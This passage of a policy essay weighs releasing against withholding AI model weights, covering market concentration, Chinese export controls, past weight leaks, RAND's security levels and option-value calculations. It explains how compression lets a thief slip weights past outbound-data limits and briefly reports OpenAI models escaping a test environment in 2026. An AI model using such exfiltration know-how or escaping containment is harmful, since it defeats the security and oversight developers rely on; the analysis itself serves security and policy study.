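Other companies' open weights can weaken this cycle by cutting into closed developers' profits. Francis (2026), in an essay for Palladium Magazine, points out that research and training can account for more than half of a leading developer's computing costs. A company that only serves another company's open-weight model avoids those costs and can charge much less. Francis, who runs an AI company that serves police forces, regards this as a threat to American military strength, because closed developers might no longer be able to afford the next model. Brooks fears that closed companies will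 become unassailable, while Francis fears that they will go bankrupt. These can't both be the main danger, and Francis's concern implies that closed developers' profits are quite easy for competitors to reduce.

Francis also raises a possibility that would be much harder to reverse. If AI models come to do most of the research on their successors, the leader's advantage might grow with every generation and never close, so a rival would gain nothing by catching up with last year's model. The British measurements of hacking ability are so far evidence against this, because the lag of open-weight models has shortened. But testers compared models that people outside the companies could use, and a developer can use a stronger unreleased model for its own research. If such a lead opened up, nobody has shown how a later release would close it. Publishing the model that does the research would spread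 its benefits but would also irreversibly spread the most dangerous ability.

A law can entrench closed companies without naming them. A developer that hosts its models can comply with an export control by blocking accounts, or with a licensing rule by changing a filter. A developer that has published its weights can do neither. Brooks describes bills in Congress that would have required a licence to publish frontier models and made some uploads and even downloads a crime. He adds that when small models are exempt, a company that improves its open model past the threshold suddenly faces obligations it may be unable to meet.

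Political influence could make such rules last. Uren repeats one anonymous source's claim to Axios that the biggest AI companies and their allies press the administration a few times a year to ban open weights. That is thin evidence, and Amodei has denied that Anthropic ever sought a ban. Regulation also doesn't always favour closed companies, since the June order applied to one of them.

A legislature can repeal a bad rule, but this tends to take years and someone has to campaign for it. In July 2026, 235 companies were willing to campaign, largely because their businesses already used or sold open models. If every developer had withheld its weights for the previous five years, most of those companies would have had no reason to. How much withholding weakens the campaign for repeal therefore depends much more on what the whole industry does than on any one model.

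Governments are trying to avoid depending on one foreign supplier. A contributor to Lawfare counted roughly 40 government-backed projects for national control of AI in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. According to CNAS, many governments see open weights as the most practical way to avoid that dependence. Singapore's national model and a model from the United Arab Emirates both build on Alibaba's Qwen.

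Experience in telecommunications suggests that a state is slow to escape dependence on a supplier. Ethiopia had Chinese companies build its network, and Lawfare reports that it needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. Replacing an AI model should be quicker because there are no cables or masts to replace. But it gets slower as an administration trains its staff and adapts its databases to one supplier's system, and a ministry that has closed its old paper procedure may have nothing to fall back on.

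### What open weights can't provide

Someone who accepts all four mechanisms may still doubt that publishing weights would fix them. A company that has a leading model's weights can compete in selling access to that model, but it still needs chips, researchers and money to train the next one. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argues that computing power is now the deciding factor because Chinese and American models are so close in ability. Brooks concedes that only a few well-funded firms may be able to build frontier models if progress depends on scale.

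Organisations that must rent machines for a model as large as Kimi K3 also depend on a cloud company, which can cut them off. They are still better off than customers of a closed model, because several hosts can offer the same weights and they can switch between them. A release can therefore lower prices and reduce the power of any one host within weeks, without changing the number of companies at the frontier.

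The supply of open models also depends on companies that can stop publishing. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, on why few firms can keep releasing them: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than its predecessor had. Alibaba published a smaller version of its previously closed Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open licence but limited commercial use of the largest version. When Meta withheld Muse Spark in April, the national projects that had built on Llama kept their copies of it but had to look elsewhere for a better base model.

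Much of that supply is Chinese, and Beijing may soon restrict it. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, which could go as far as a bar on public release. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

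On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the best-performing models as a main target. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. That exemption makes sense because technology that is already public can't be withdrawn. The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so Chinese companies could keep selling hosted access abroad even where they could no longer publish the weights.

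If the final rules keep that distinction, foreign users of China's best models may, like Anthropic's customers in June, end up relying on a service that another government can order shut down. Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, read the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the simplified licensing could still allow a milder outcome.

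So a country that avoids American companies by adopting Chinese open weights takes on another dependence. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that widespread use of these models could change who relies on whom. Lawfare compares the weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment of twenty years ago, a nearly free product that leads its users to adopt the rest of the supplier's technology.

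The comparison holds for updates, chips and technical help, but less well for the model itself. If Beijing stopped all releases tomorrow, Singapore could keep running the Qwen weights it has, and would have months or years to find a replacement as its copy fell behind. A customer who lost access to a hosted model might have only a few hours to replace it.

### Does the concentration persist?

The best available figures suggest that customers can switch models quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the text in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. RedMonk cites a report of a similar rise, from 4.5% of business use in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. Over that period the best American models were closed, and their developers had the money,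 customers and usage data that are supposed to protect a lead.

These figures exaggerate how readily customers switch models in the market as a whole. People choose OpenRouter because it makes switching easy, and its statistics exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also measure text rather than revenue, so they overstate the commercial importance of cheap models used for bulk work. Kahn reported in June that a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so investors evidently did not think open models had ruined the closed developers. The figures show that a large lead in customers can disappear within two years where switching is easy, but they don't show how readily a bank or ministry that has spent years adapting to one supplier would switch.

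They also depend on somebody having published good weights. If DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had all kept their weights closed, customers could still have moved to those companies' cheaper hosted services, but they could not have run the models themselves or chosen among hosts.

Brookings offers Linux and Android as precedents, though it calls the analogy imperfect. Both show that open software can succeed commercially, and Linux did so against closed systems that companies already used on their servers. Its success suggests that the entrenchment of closed developers can be reversed, though Linux took about a decade. Android is less encouraging, because Google publishes much of the code but still controls most of what matters to phone makers.

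Competition law could act on concentration directly, but slowly. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company broke up in 1984. The government sued Google over internet search in October 2020 and won in August 2024, and in September 2025 the court ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals. A case against an AI developer on that schedule would outlast several generations of models. Companies are also generally free to refuse to share a product with competitors, so an authority could not win just by proving that a developer kept its weights private.

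A legislature or court could instead require access. It could order the company to publish the weights, which the company could do in a day. But nobody could undo the release if the model later proved dangerous, so a regulator who is unsure of the risk has the same reason for caution as the developer. Alternatively, it could require the company to serve all customers, including competitors, on equal terms. A regulator can tighten, relax or end that obligation, which would address refusals to deal and unfair prices. It would not prevent a government from ordering the service shut, and it would do little for researchers who need to look inside the model.

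Late release is the weakest of these remedies. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a developer that waits two years will probably publish a model the public can already match. Historians and owners of old software may welcome the release, but few customers will go back to the old model. A developer that wants later publication to limit its market power has to release the weights while the model is still worth using, which is also when the added risk of misuse is highest.

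Substitutes weaken both the case against releasing a model and the case against withholding it. If good open-weight models already exist, one more release adds little risk, and withholding one more model entrenches nobody. If no substitute exists, release may give attackers something new, and withholding may give the developer a monopoly. A company therefore can't consistently defend a release by saying that everyone already has the same ability while also warning that withholding the model would leave the public dependent on a few firms.

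A company deciding whether to release one model can usually treat entrenchment as a minor concern, provided that other developers are still releasing open models of similar capability. A government making rules for every developer can't count on those releases, and neither can the company with the strongest open model in its class, particularly if Chinese developers stop releasing theirs.

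## Allowing for leaked, stolen and copied models

A developer that withholds weights can publish them later, but someone with access may post them online first, or an intruder may steal them. The developer then has no more control over those copies than over weights it chose to release. Withholding can therefore end against the developer's will, and nobody can restore it after a leak or theft.

### Leaks since 2022

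The image generator Stable Diffusion reportedly appeared on the web forum 4chan in August 2022, before its planned release, and users made fake pornographic pictures of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. Its developer was about to publish the weights anyway, so it lost control of them only a few days early.

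NovelAI, a company that sells a storytelling service, had no such plan for its image generator. The company launched the generator on 3 October 2022, Nieman Lab reports, and the tool drew Japanese-style cartoons noticeably better than Stable Diffusion did. The company said intruders broke into its code repositories three days after the launch. The weights were soon circulating as a torrent, a download in which users pass pieces of a file to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. A forum post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes a copyright complaint about the leaked files that NovelAI's owner apparently sent to Google that November. Another user dismissed the post as spam, so it is weak evidence of how the company responded.

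The best-documented leak is of LLaMA, a family of Meta language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a torrent link on 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA* also reports that LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. Futurism's *Loose Lips* concluded that the leaker most likely had approved access. CyberScoop found the model on several torrents, and one user formally proposed that Meta add a torrent link to its own page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

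Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta said some people had tried to get around the approval process and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to cut off access to llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the project's network, most of them copies made by other users. This removed a convenient way to get LLaMA but did not affect the torrents.

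In a letter of 6 June (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta that it "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and whether it had considered hosted access instead. They also requested any assessment Meta had made, before sending out the weights, of what would happen if other people got them. The misuse they cited was mild, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. VentureBeat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Meta was already leaning towards open release and may not have fought the leak very hard, so the case doesn't show how much a more determined company could achieve.

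The French company Mistral did little to fight the leak of one of its models. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unknown language model on Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that the model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most early tests. Mistral's chief, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch didn't ask for its removal. According to VentureBeat, he left a comment under the files suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

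Meta and Mistral had already given the weights of these two language models to outsiders, so nobody had to break in to get them. A watermark can help a company identify which recipient leaked a file, and may deter some people from leaking, but it doesn't undo a leak.

### What became public in 2025 and 2026

No theft or leak of a leading developer's withheld weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026, although AI companies had other data stolen or exposed. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In May a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. Mistral said its core systems were unaffected, according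 to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). In July, OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) reported that a hacker had broken into the music generator Suno and exposed its source code and customer data.

Source code is much smaller than a large model's weights, so intruders can take it more easily. The lack of known weight thefts may mean that weights are better protected, that they are harder to move, or that the thieves have kept quiet. A spy agency that steals a model has good reason not to publish it, and the victim may not notice the theft. The national security experts whom RAND interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

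### How hard weights are to steal

RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. It asked more than 30 experts which attackers could carry out each one, then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
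| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Ordinary cloud security and multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
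| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to any outside network |

SL3 is the first security level designed to protect against insiders, so a company could meet every SL2 requirement and still have little protection against an employee who wanted to steal the weights. The experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

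In 2024, RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Since then, AI models have become able to find software flaws by the thousand. Such models help both defenders and attackers of data centres, so it's hard to say whether the five levels have become easier or harder to reach.

Developers now tend to promise more security as their models become more dangerous. Commey describes Anthropic's policy as requiring stricter protection of a model's weights once the model crosses a set threshold of ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, mainly against non-state attackers. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Outsiders can learn from a list of controls what a company is trying to do, but not how likely a theft remains.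 The escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment in July 2026 showed that a barrier inside a leading laboratory could fail, though it was not a theft of weights.

Limits on outgoing data help prevent theft because model weights are so large. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, examine how a thief could get around these limits by compressing the weights first. Suppose an intruder can smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm. A file of 1.5 terabytes, roughly the size of Kimi K3 at 4.25 bits per weight, would take 150 days. Compressing it to a quarter of that size would cut the time to about 38 days, leaving the security team much less time to notice. The stolen copy might work a little worse than the original, but people were keen to use the compressed copy of Mistral's model even though it also worked a little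 worse.

### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a hosted model's ability without access to its weights, by training its own model on the hosted model's answers. RAND includes it among the 38 methods of attack, although the experts were very unsure how well such AI-specific methods work. The copier still needs a good model to start from and its own computing power, and it can learn only from what appears in the answers, so distillation is best treated as a partial leak. Developers can close the accounts involved, but copiers can open many more. The OECD reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities.

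In July 2026, just before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale through a "sophisticated internal platform". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot, doubted that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was. Uren reports that Nathan Lambert also thought the effect of distillation was overstated and expects it to matter less as training methods change.

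The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points to a pattern in the scores that would fit the accusation. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on general tests but scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, where they scored 76.2%. Kratsios had named Anthropic's Fable as a source, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. Answers collected from Claude models would therefore contain plenty of programming but very little exploit-building, and a model trained on them would show the same gap.

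Moonshot may also have put less effort into training for hacking ability, which Z.ai's own post-training raised quickly in GLM-5.3. The dates make Fable less likely to be the main source. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June, before Anthropic switched it off, and for about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on the 16th. That left very little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer, so the dates are weaker evidence against the broader accusation.

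If The Decoder's explanation is right, hosted access protects a model's most dangerous abilities from distillation as long as the filters work. Stolen weights, however, would include those abilities. Anything Moonshot did learn from American models is now permanently public because it published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July.

### The chance that weights stay private

Suppose a developer's weights leak at a constant yearly rate h. During a short period Δt, the chance of a leak is about h × Δt, if there has been none so far. To stay private for t years, the weights have to survive every one of these periods in turn. Multiplying the chances together, and making the periods shorter and shorter, gives

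chance of staying private for t years = exp(−ht)

| Yearly leak rate h | Private after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 61% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 8% |

Leak rates from separate sources add up, so a developer thinking of sharing weights with trusted partners can estimate the added risk. If the developer's own rate is 0.1 per year and each of 20 partners adds 0.01, the total is 0.3. The chance of two years without a leak drops from 82% to 55%, even though each partner alone is unlikely to leak the weights.

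Nobody knows h for any real company. It can't be estimated from the public cases, because they leave out secret thefts and nobody has counted how many withheld models were at risk in the same years. The rate probably also changes over time. A new model attracts more thieves than an old one, and LLaMA leaked only a week after Meta began to share it. Companies' risks are also linked, since a flaw in software that several of them use could expose all their weights in the same month.

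The formula is more useful for working backward from a target to the h it requires. A developer that wants a 90% chance of keeping its weights private for two years needs h to be no higher than about 0.05. It can then ask its security staff whether they believe h is that low, and against which attackers. How much a given leak rate should change the decision depends on what the developer expects to gain by waiting.

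### How a leak differs from a release

Published, leaked and secretly stolen weights may be identical files, but they don't reach the same people.

| | Release | Public leak | Secret theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Anyone, through well-known sites and cloud companies | Anyone willing to look for an unofficial copy | The thief, and whoever the thief shares it with |
| Delay | None, once the developer decides | Unpredictable | Unpredictable, and the developer may never find out |
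| Legality | The licence allows use | Users have no permission from the developer | The theft is a crime almost everywhere |
| Technical support | Instructions, updates and ready-made software | Volunteers, if the model is popular | The thief's own engineers |

A public leak can give attackers most of what a release would, but give defenders much less, because defenders care more about whether using the model is legal. A hospital's security team, for example, is unlikely to run a model from a 4chan torrent, because its lawyers would object and it couldn't be sure that nobody had tampered with the files. Secret theft favors attackers even more, since defenders get nothing and may not know that they need to prepare.

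A developer also chooses the date of a release, so it can first run fine-tuning tests, warn the makers of vulnerable software and publish instructions. A leak may come before any of this is done. A developer that takes the risk of a leak seriously should therefore do much of this work on withheld models too. Blumenthal and Hawley made roughly this point when they asked what Meta had assessed in advance.

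### Whom withholding delays

Supporters of release and supporters of withholding both cite leaks. The first group argues that withholding is less safe than it looks, because it may fail and the most capable attackers may have the weights while ordinary defenders are still waiting for permission. ORF Middle East drew this kind of lesson from the Hugging Face intrusion, arguing that any organisation connected to the internet may need to defend itself and that spreading models with hacking skills more widely is "a security priority". Those who favour withholding can reply that LLaMA is a clear example of premise 1, since nobody could recall its weights. They can add that the risk of theft by a few people is a reason to protect the weights better rather than give them to everyone.

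Commey works out when withholding gives attackers an advantage over defenders, which depends largely on which group gets round the restriction faster. As before, λ is the yearly rate at which a group finds a substitute by any route, with λ_S for skilled attackers and λ_D for ordinary defenders. Later access is discounted at a rate ρ, so with ρ = 0.35, access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today.

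Someone who gets a substitute at time T has it from then on, and the discounted value of that access is exp(−ρT) ÷ ρ. T is random, so the formula needs the average of exp(−ρT), which for a constant rate λ is λ ÷ (λ + ρ). The expected amount of access is therefore

A = λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)]

A group's discounted time with the ability, A, rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. So withholding the weights gives attackers more of this time than defenders if attackers find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D), and less if they find them more slowly, whatever the discount rate.

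Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Attackers then get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Before rounding, the difference is 0.18 discounted years, or about two months of access at today's value.

A release on the first day would close this gap by giving both groups the maximum, 1 ÷ 0.35, or 2.86 discounted years. Defenders would gain 0.95 and attackers 0.77. Attackers would lose their advantage but still have considerably more access than before. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm they do with that access and how much of the harm defenders can prevent. Commey says that the condition doesn't by itself favour release.

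It also leaves out opportunists, who would misuse a model only if they could download it for free. A release also favours attackers in Commey's own counterexamples. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, a release adds 3.7 times as much ability for attackers as for defenders, measured after one year. Defenders might reach a rate like that if companies gave them hosted access quickly and didn't block their work the way Hugging Face's was blocked. A release can also favour attackers when they find substitutes faster than defenders, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

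Suppose attackers and defenders would both find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 by ordinary means, and theft adds 0.25 for attackers alone. This split is invented, but the attackers' total matches Commey's 0.95. Under this split, theft accounts for the attackers' whole advantage of 0.18 discounted years. A developer that stopped the theft through better security would remove the advantage without releasing anything. A public leak would also remove it if defenders were willing to use the leaked copy, but it would give opportunists access to the model too.

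If a hostile state already has an equally good model, whether it stole the weights or trained its own, better security comes too late. Commey points out that withholding the weights then deprives defenders of tools without changing what that state can do. Withholding may still be worthwhile because it keeps the weights from everyone else. A developer that discovers a secret theft could reasonably keep withholding the weights from the public, but it should get the model to the state's likely targets as fast as it can.

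## Calculating when waiting is worth its cost

By this stage a developer may have rough estimates of how long a release would add risk, how much would be lost by withholding and how likely a leak is, but it still has to use them to make a decision. Under Premise 3 of the asymmetry claim, it should prefer the choice that someone can still undo. The premise doesn't specify how much benefit to give up for that. In the 1970s, economists developed a way to calculate this amount for decisions about forests and roads.

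### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave the problem its standard form. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of a government deciding whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, when nobody yet knows how much people will value the forest later. If the government keeps the forest, it can still log it next year, but it can't undo the logging. Arrow and Fisher argued that the expected benefits of logging "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

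Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that next year the standing forest will be worth 6, and that logging will turn out to be worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. Planners who use averages compare 6 with 5 and expect to keep the forest, for a value of 6. But if they will know the truth by next year, they can log when logging is worth 10 and keep the forest when it is worth 0. That gives 10 half the time and 6 the other half, or 8 on average. The extra 2 is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

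option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where P and D are the later values of preserving and developing, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true.

Logging this year commits the planners to logging next year too, and next year's logging is worth 5 on average. So this year's profit from logging has to exceed this year's value of the forest by more than 3, the gap between 8 and 5. Planners who didn't account for what they would learn would require a margin of only 1.

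Option value is never negative, because planners can always ignore what they learn. Fisher points out that it disappears if waiting teaches nothing. The OECD likewise names uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as its three ingredients. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, adds that irreversibility affects today's choice only if it could plausibly constrain a later decision. If no test result could make a developer want a weak model's weights back, the permanence of the copies is no reason to wait.

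Releasing now is therefore justified only if it is better than waiting, not just better than never releasing. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, describes a case where acting now is better than never acting but worse than waiting. A policy to cut pollution costs $2 billion, which the government can't recover, and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But in ten years the government will know whether each ton of pollutant does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Waiting and adopting the policy only in the $30 case is worth $87 million more than adopting it today.

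### Irreversible losses on both sides

In Pindyck's example the irreversible act is spending money to protect the environment, so option value favours polluting for longer. But pollution is hard to reverse too. Pindyck assumes that about 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% disappears, adopting the policy at once is worth $162 million more than waiting.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described this tension in climate policy. People who are still learning about the climate may want to emit less today in case the damage proves permanent, but they may also want to spend less on equipment that cuts emissions in case it proves unnecessary. Bretteville and Aaheim (2003), in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy*, explain that which effect is stronger in Kolstad's analysis depends on how fast pollution decays, how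 fast the equipment wears out and how much damage people expect. If people learn slowly enough compared with the rates of decay and wear, the prospect of learning makes no difference.

Kolstad gave more weight to the wasted equipment, which supported waiting before cutting emissions. According to Bretteville and Aaheim, the economists Brekke and Lystad later noticed that Kolstad had assumed the equipment would last forever. When they assumed instead that it wore out, even slowly, the conclusion reversed.

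Release decisions also depend on how long losses last. Copies of released weights last forever, but the risk they add may fade as substitutes appear. Withholding can cause temporary losses, such as higher prices that fall once a rival publishes a model, and permanent ones, such as the theft of private data while a security team lacked a usable tool. Because both choices can cause irreversible losses, a developer can't decide on irreversibility alone and should compare how large the losses on each side are and how long they last.

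Sunstein makes this point about environmental rules in general: "we are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which carry their own lasting risks, and it can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions. Sunstein also notes that every choice is irreversible in a trivial sense, since someone who plays tennis this afternoon can't go back and spend the time working. Permanence matters when the loss is serious. On this view, "wait and learn" makes sense only if waiting loses very little.

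Sunstein used that test against delay in climate policy, where the cautious course is to act early, but it also applies to withholding model weights, where the cautious course is to wait. One way to pass the test is to withhold the weights temporarily. Kolstad's companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A decision to withhold that expires on a set date unless renewed has a similar advantage over an indefinite one.

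### A two-period example

The figures in this example are invented. Releasing a model yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case people who have it cause harm of 150 in the second period.

If the developer releases the model now, it expects a payoff of 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 20 − 15 = 5. Never releasing is worth 0, so releasing now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the developer instead waits one period, learns whether the model is dangerous and releases it only if it is safe, it expects 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is better by 4 because it gives up the first period's 10 but raises the second period's expected payoff from −5 to 9.

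The better choice depends heavily on d, the chance of danger. Releasing now is worth 20 − 150d and waiting is worth 10 − 10d, so releasing now is better only if d is below 1/14, or about 7%. Under the ordinary test, which compares release only with never releasing, release is justified until d reaches 2/15, or about 13%. If d is between 7% and 13%, a developer using that test will publish a model that it should have held back for a while.

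The example so far favours waiting because it assumes that the developer always learns the truth, the weights never leak and nothing else is lost. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| New assumption | Value of waiting | Value of releasing now | Releasing now is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting has a permanent cost c | 9 − c | 5 | c is above 4 |
| The weights leak during the wait with chance k | 9 − 24k | 5 | k is above 1/6 (17%) |
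| The developer learns the truth with chance p | 9p | 5 | p is below 5/9 (56%) |
| A substitute causes the same harm anyway with chance s | 9 + s | 5 + 15s | s is above 2/7 (29%) |

The **permanent cost** c covers losses that a later release doesn't repair, such as a missed audit that would have found a fault while millions of people relied on the model. It doesn't include the benefit of 10 that people miss in the first period. The example already counts that benefit, so adding it to c would count it twice.

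**Leaks.** A leak brings the expected harm of 15 and, in this version, no benefit, because law-abiding users avoid leaked files. If the chance of a leak is k, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − k) − 15k, or 9 − 24k. Releasing now is better if k is above 1/6, which corresponds to a constant leak rate of about 0.18 a year if a period lasts one year, and half that rate if it lasts two.

The developer could also respond to a leak by publishing the weights officially, so that law-abiding users get their benefit of 10. If everyone who would misuse the model has already found the leaked copy, this adds no harm. The net loss from a leak then falls from 15 to 5, and the threshold rises from 1/6 to 2/7. In practice, some opportunists who missed the leak will find the official page, so the threshold for most models should lie between 1/6 and 2/7.

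If the developer learns nothing during the wait, a release in the second period is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer keeps the weights private and gets 0. Waiting has value only because the developer might learn something, which happens with probability p.

When another model would cause the same harm anyway, the release can't be blamed for that harm. If s is the chance that such a substitute appears, releasing now is worth 20 − 15 × (1 − s), or 5 + 15s. If the developer waits and a substitute appears, a release in the second period adds no harm and is worth 10. If no substitute appears, waiting is still worth 9. Someone who counts all the harm, whoever causes it, would value releasing now at 5 and waiting at 9 − 14s. The value of s above which releasing now is better is the same under both ways of counting.

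This last assumption can change the result more than any other. The chance that a substitute in hacking arrives within a year is about 89%, using the fading formula and an average wait of 5.5 months. If each period lasts a year, releasing now is worth about 18.3 and waiting about 9.9. But the example puts all the harm in the second period, after the substitute has arrived. Harm in the first months would count in full against the release. The calculation also assumes that other companies' releases don't depend on this decision.

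Small changes can also add up. Suppose waiting causes a permanent loss of 1, the weights have a 6% chance of leaking, and the developer has an 80% chance of learning the truth. Each change alone leaves waiting comfortably ahead. Together they make waiting worth 0.94 × 0.8 × 9 − 0.06 × 15 − 1, or about 4.87, slightly less than releasing now. A developer that dismisses each objection separately as too weak to matter can therefore reach the wrong answer.

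The example also measures everything in one unit, which some people will reject. Sunstein discusses a second meaning of irreversible harm, in which the lost thing is unique and nothing else can make up for it. Sunstein's case is an extinct species, but many people would feel the same about deaths from a pandemic. They can still use the example to see which facts the decision depends on, then decide separately whether any benefit could justify the risk.

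### What waiting can teach

With p, learning is all or nothing, but real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test passes every safe model but misses a fraction m of the dangerous ones. Each miss causes a net loss of 150 − 10, or 140, and 10% of models are dangerous, so waiting is worth 9 − 14m. That beats releasing now only if m is below 2/7, meaning the test catches more than about 71% of dangerous models. False alarms matter less here. If the test never misses a dangerous model but wrongly fails a fraction f of the safe ones, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − f), which beats releasing now if f is below 4/9.

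How much a developer can learn without releasing the weights depends on what it doesn't know. It can test what a skilled attacker could make the model do by fine-tuning a private copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But such a test can miss a lot, as the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3 did, and it can't show what later post-training might add.

Providers can answer other questions by running a hosted service. Commey suggests that they record how often banned users get back in, how concentrated abuse is among accounts, and how often filters refuse legitimate work on a security incident. These records probably understate what attackers would do with a private copy, because careful criminals avoid a service that monitors them.

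Commey also lists six unmeasured quantities that are needed to make a release decision. For each one, the table shows what a developer could plausibly learn while keeping the weights private.

| Unmeasured quantity | What a developer could learn before release |
|---|---|
| How often provider controls block legitimate defenders, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay on the defender's machines | Most of it, from its own records and from trials |
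| How long defenders take to turn access into tested, working protection | A good deal, by giving some of them access, though the chosen ones may be faster than the rest |
| How long ordinary defenders would need to get a substitute that they can legally use, and at what cost | A good deal, by asking them |
| How long skilled attackers would need to get a substitute by any route | Little, because they hide what they have |
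| How many attackers would act only if the weights were free to download, and how much harm they would do | Little, except by comparison with earlier releases |
| How much extra protection many independent users would produce, and how the cost of attack compares with the cost of defence | Some of the costs, but little about what independent users would do |

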